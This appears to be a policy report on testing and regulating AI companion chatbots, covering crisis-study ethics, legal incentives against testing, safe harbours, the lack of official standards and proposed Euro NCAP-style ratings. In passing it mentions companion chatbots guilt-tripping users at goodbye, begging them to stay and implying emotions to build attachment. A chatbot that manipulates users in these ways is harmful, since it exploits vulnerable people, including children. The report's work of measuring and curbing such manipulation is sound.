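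Studies of people in crisis need stricter rules. No group should get a weaker response to a suicidal message for the sake of comparison, and someone has to be ready to help if a study reveals that a participant is in danger. Under European law, researchers who want to study a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would have to register it and get it approved as a medical device, even though the same patients can use it at home without any such check. Goutbeek considers this perverse and wants studies of these products to be exempt. That seems reasonable if ethics review remains compulsory, since the patients are already exposed to the chatbot.

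### Why a company may prefer not to know

A company that finds harm may have to fix it, and its report may become evidence against the company. Court filings made public in November 2025 allege that Meta ended a study in 2020 after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that a company that voluntarily makes its AI companion less addictive loses users to rivals that don't, and proposes regulating companions with tools used for drugs and medical devices. According to MLex, a report for the European Commission recommended in July that providers bear the burden of proof. Such a rule would give providers less reason to remain ignorant of their products' effects, because without evidence they could not show that their products were safe.

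A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that test, would instead reduce the legal risk of finding problems. Under American lending law, lenders that voluntarily test themselves for discrimination, for instance with matched applicants, have since 1996 been able to keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs if they correct any likely violation. The protection does not extend to ordinary loan files. The AI Act guidelines create an incentive for companies not to test their chatbots, which similar protection would weaken.

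One argument against this is that companies would control what they tested and could use a lenient test as a defence. Another is that secrecy would deprive injured users of the best evidence, which they can rarely produce themselves. A third is that companies should not be rewarded for testing that the law already requires.

Offering companies a lower fine seems better than letting them keep their results secret. In exchange, a company would register its study plan with the regulator beforehand, hand over all the results and fix any problems it found by a deadline. Injured users could still sue. The case for protecting outside auditors is simpler. Many services forbid fake accounts in their terms, so an auditor who poses as a child risks a ban or a lawsuit for work that a regulator might want done.

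### Is there an official test?

As of early December 2026, no standards body or regulator appears to have published a method or a pass mark for testing whether a chatbot exploits vulnerable users. Akbulut and colleagues call standards for evaluating manipulation "still nascent". The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting.

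Several documents come close:

- The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but this part covers only models above a threshold of computing power. Goutbeek observes that people formed intense attachments to much weaker ones.
- The British government's product safety guidance for education, which Tech Policy Press describes, warns against systems that imply emotions or try to build personal relationships with users. It is a list of things to avoid and sets no permitted rate.
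- The engineering association IEEE has standards on age-appropriate services and on simulated empathy, which mainly describe how to run a design process.
- Google DeepMind has released its own materials, which King (2026) calls the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation. It is one company's method, and regulators have not adopted it.

A standard that allows no guilt trips would be impossible to verify. A chatbot that uses none in 1,000 test goodbyes could still use them in up to about 3 of every 1,000 goodbyes. Setting a higher limit means choosing how many guilt trips a child may receive, and that decision belongs to legislators or regulators.

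Goutbeek proposes that an independent body publish ratings of AI companions, modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but after it gave the Rover 100 one star, sales collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making the car. Market pressure may be weaker for companions, because some users want a chatbot that begs them to stay. Ratings would probably influence parents and schools more than users.

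Cars with five-star safety ratings had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries in real crashes than cars with two stars, which supports the ratings. To check a chatbot rating in the same way, researchers would have to compare the scores with what later happened to users, using data that the companies hold.
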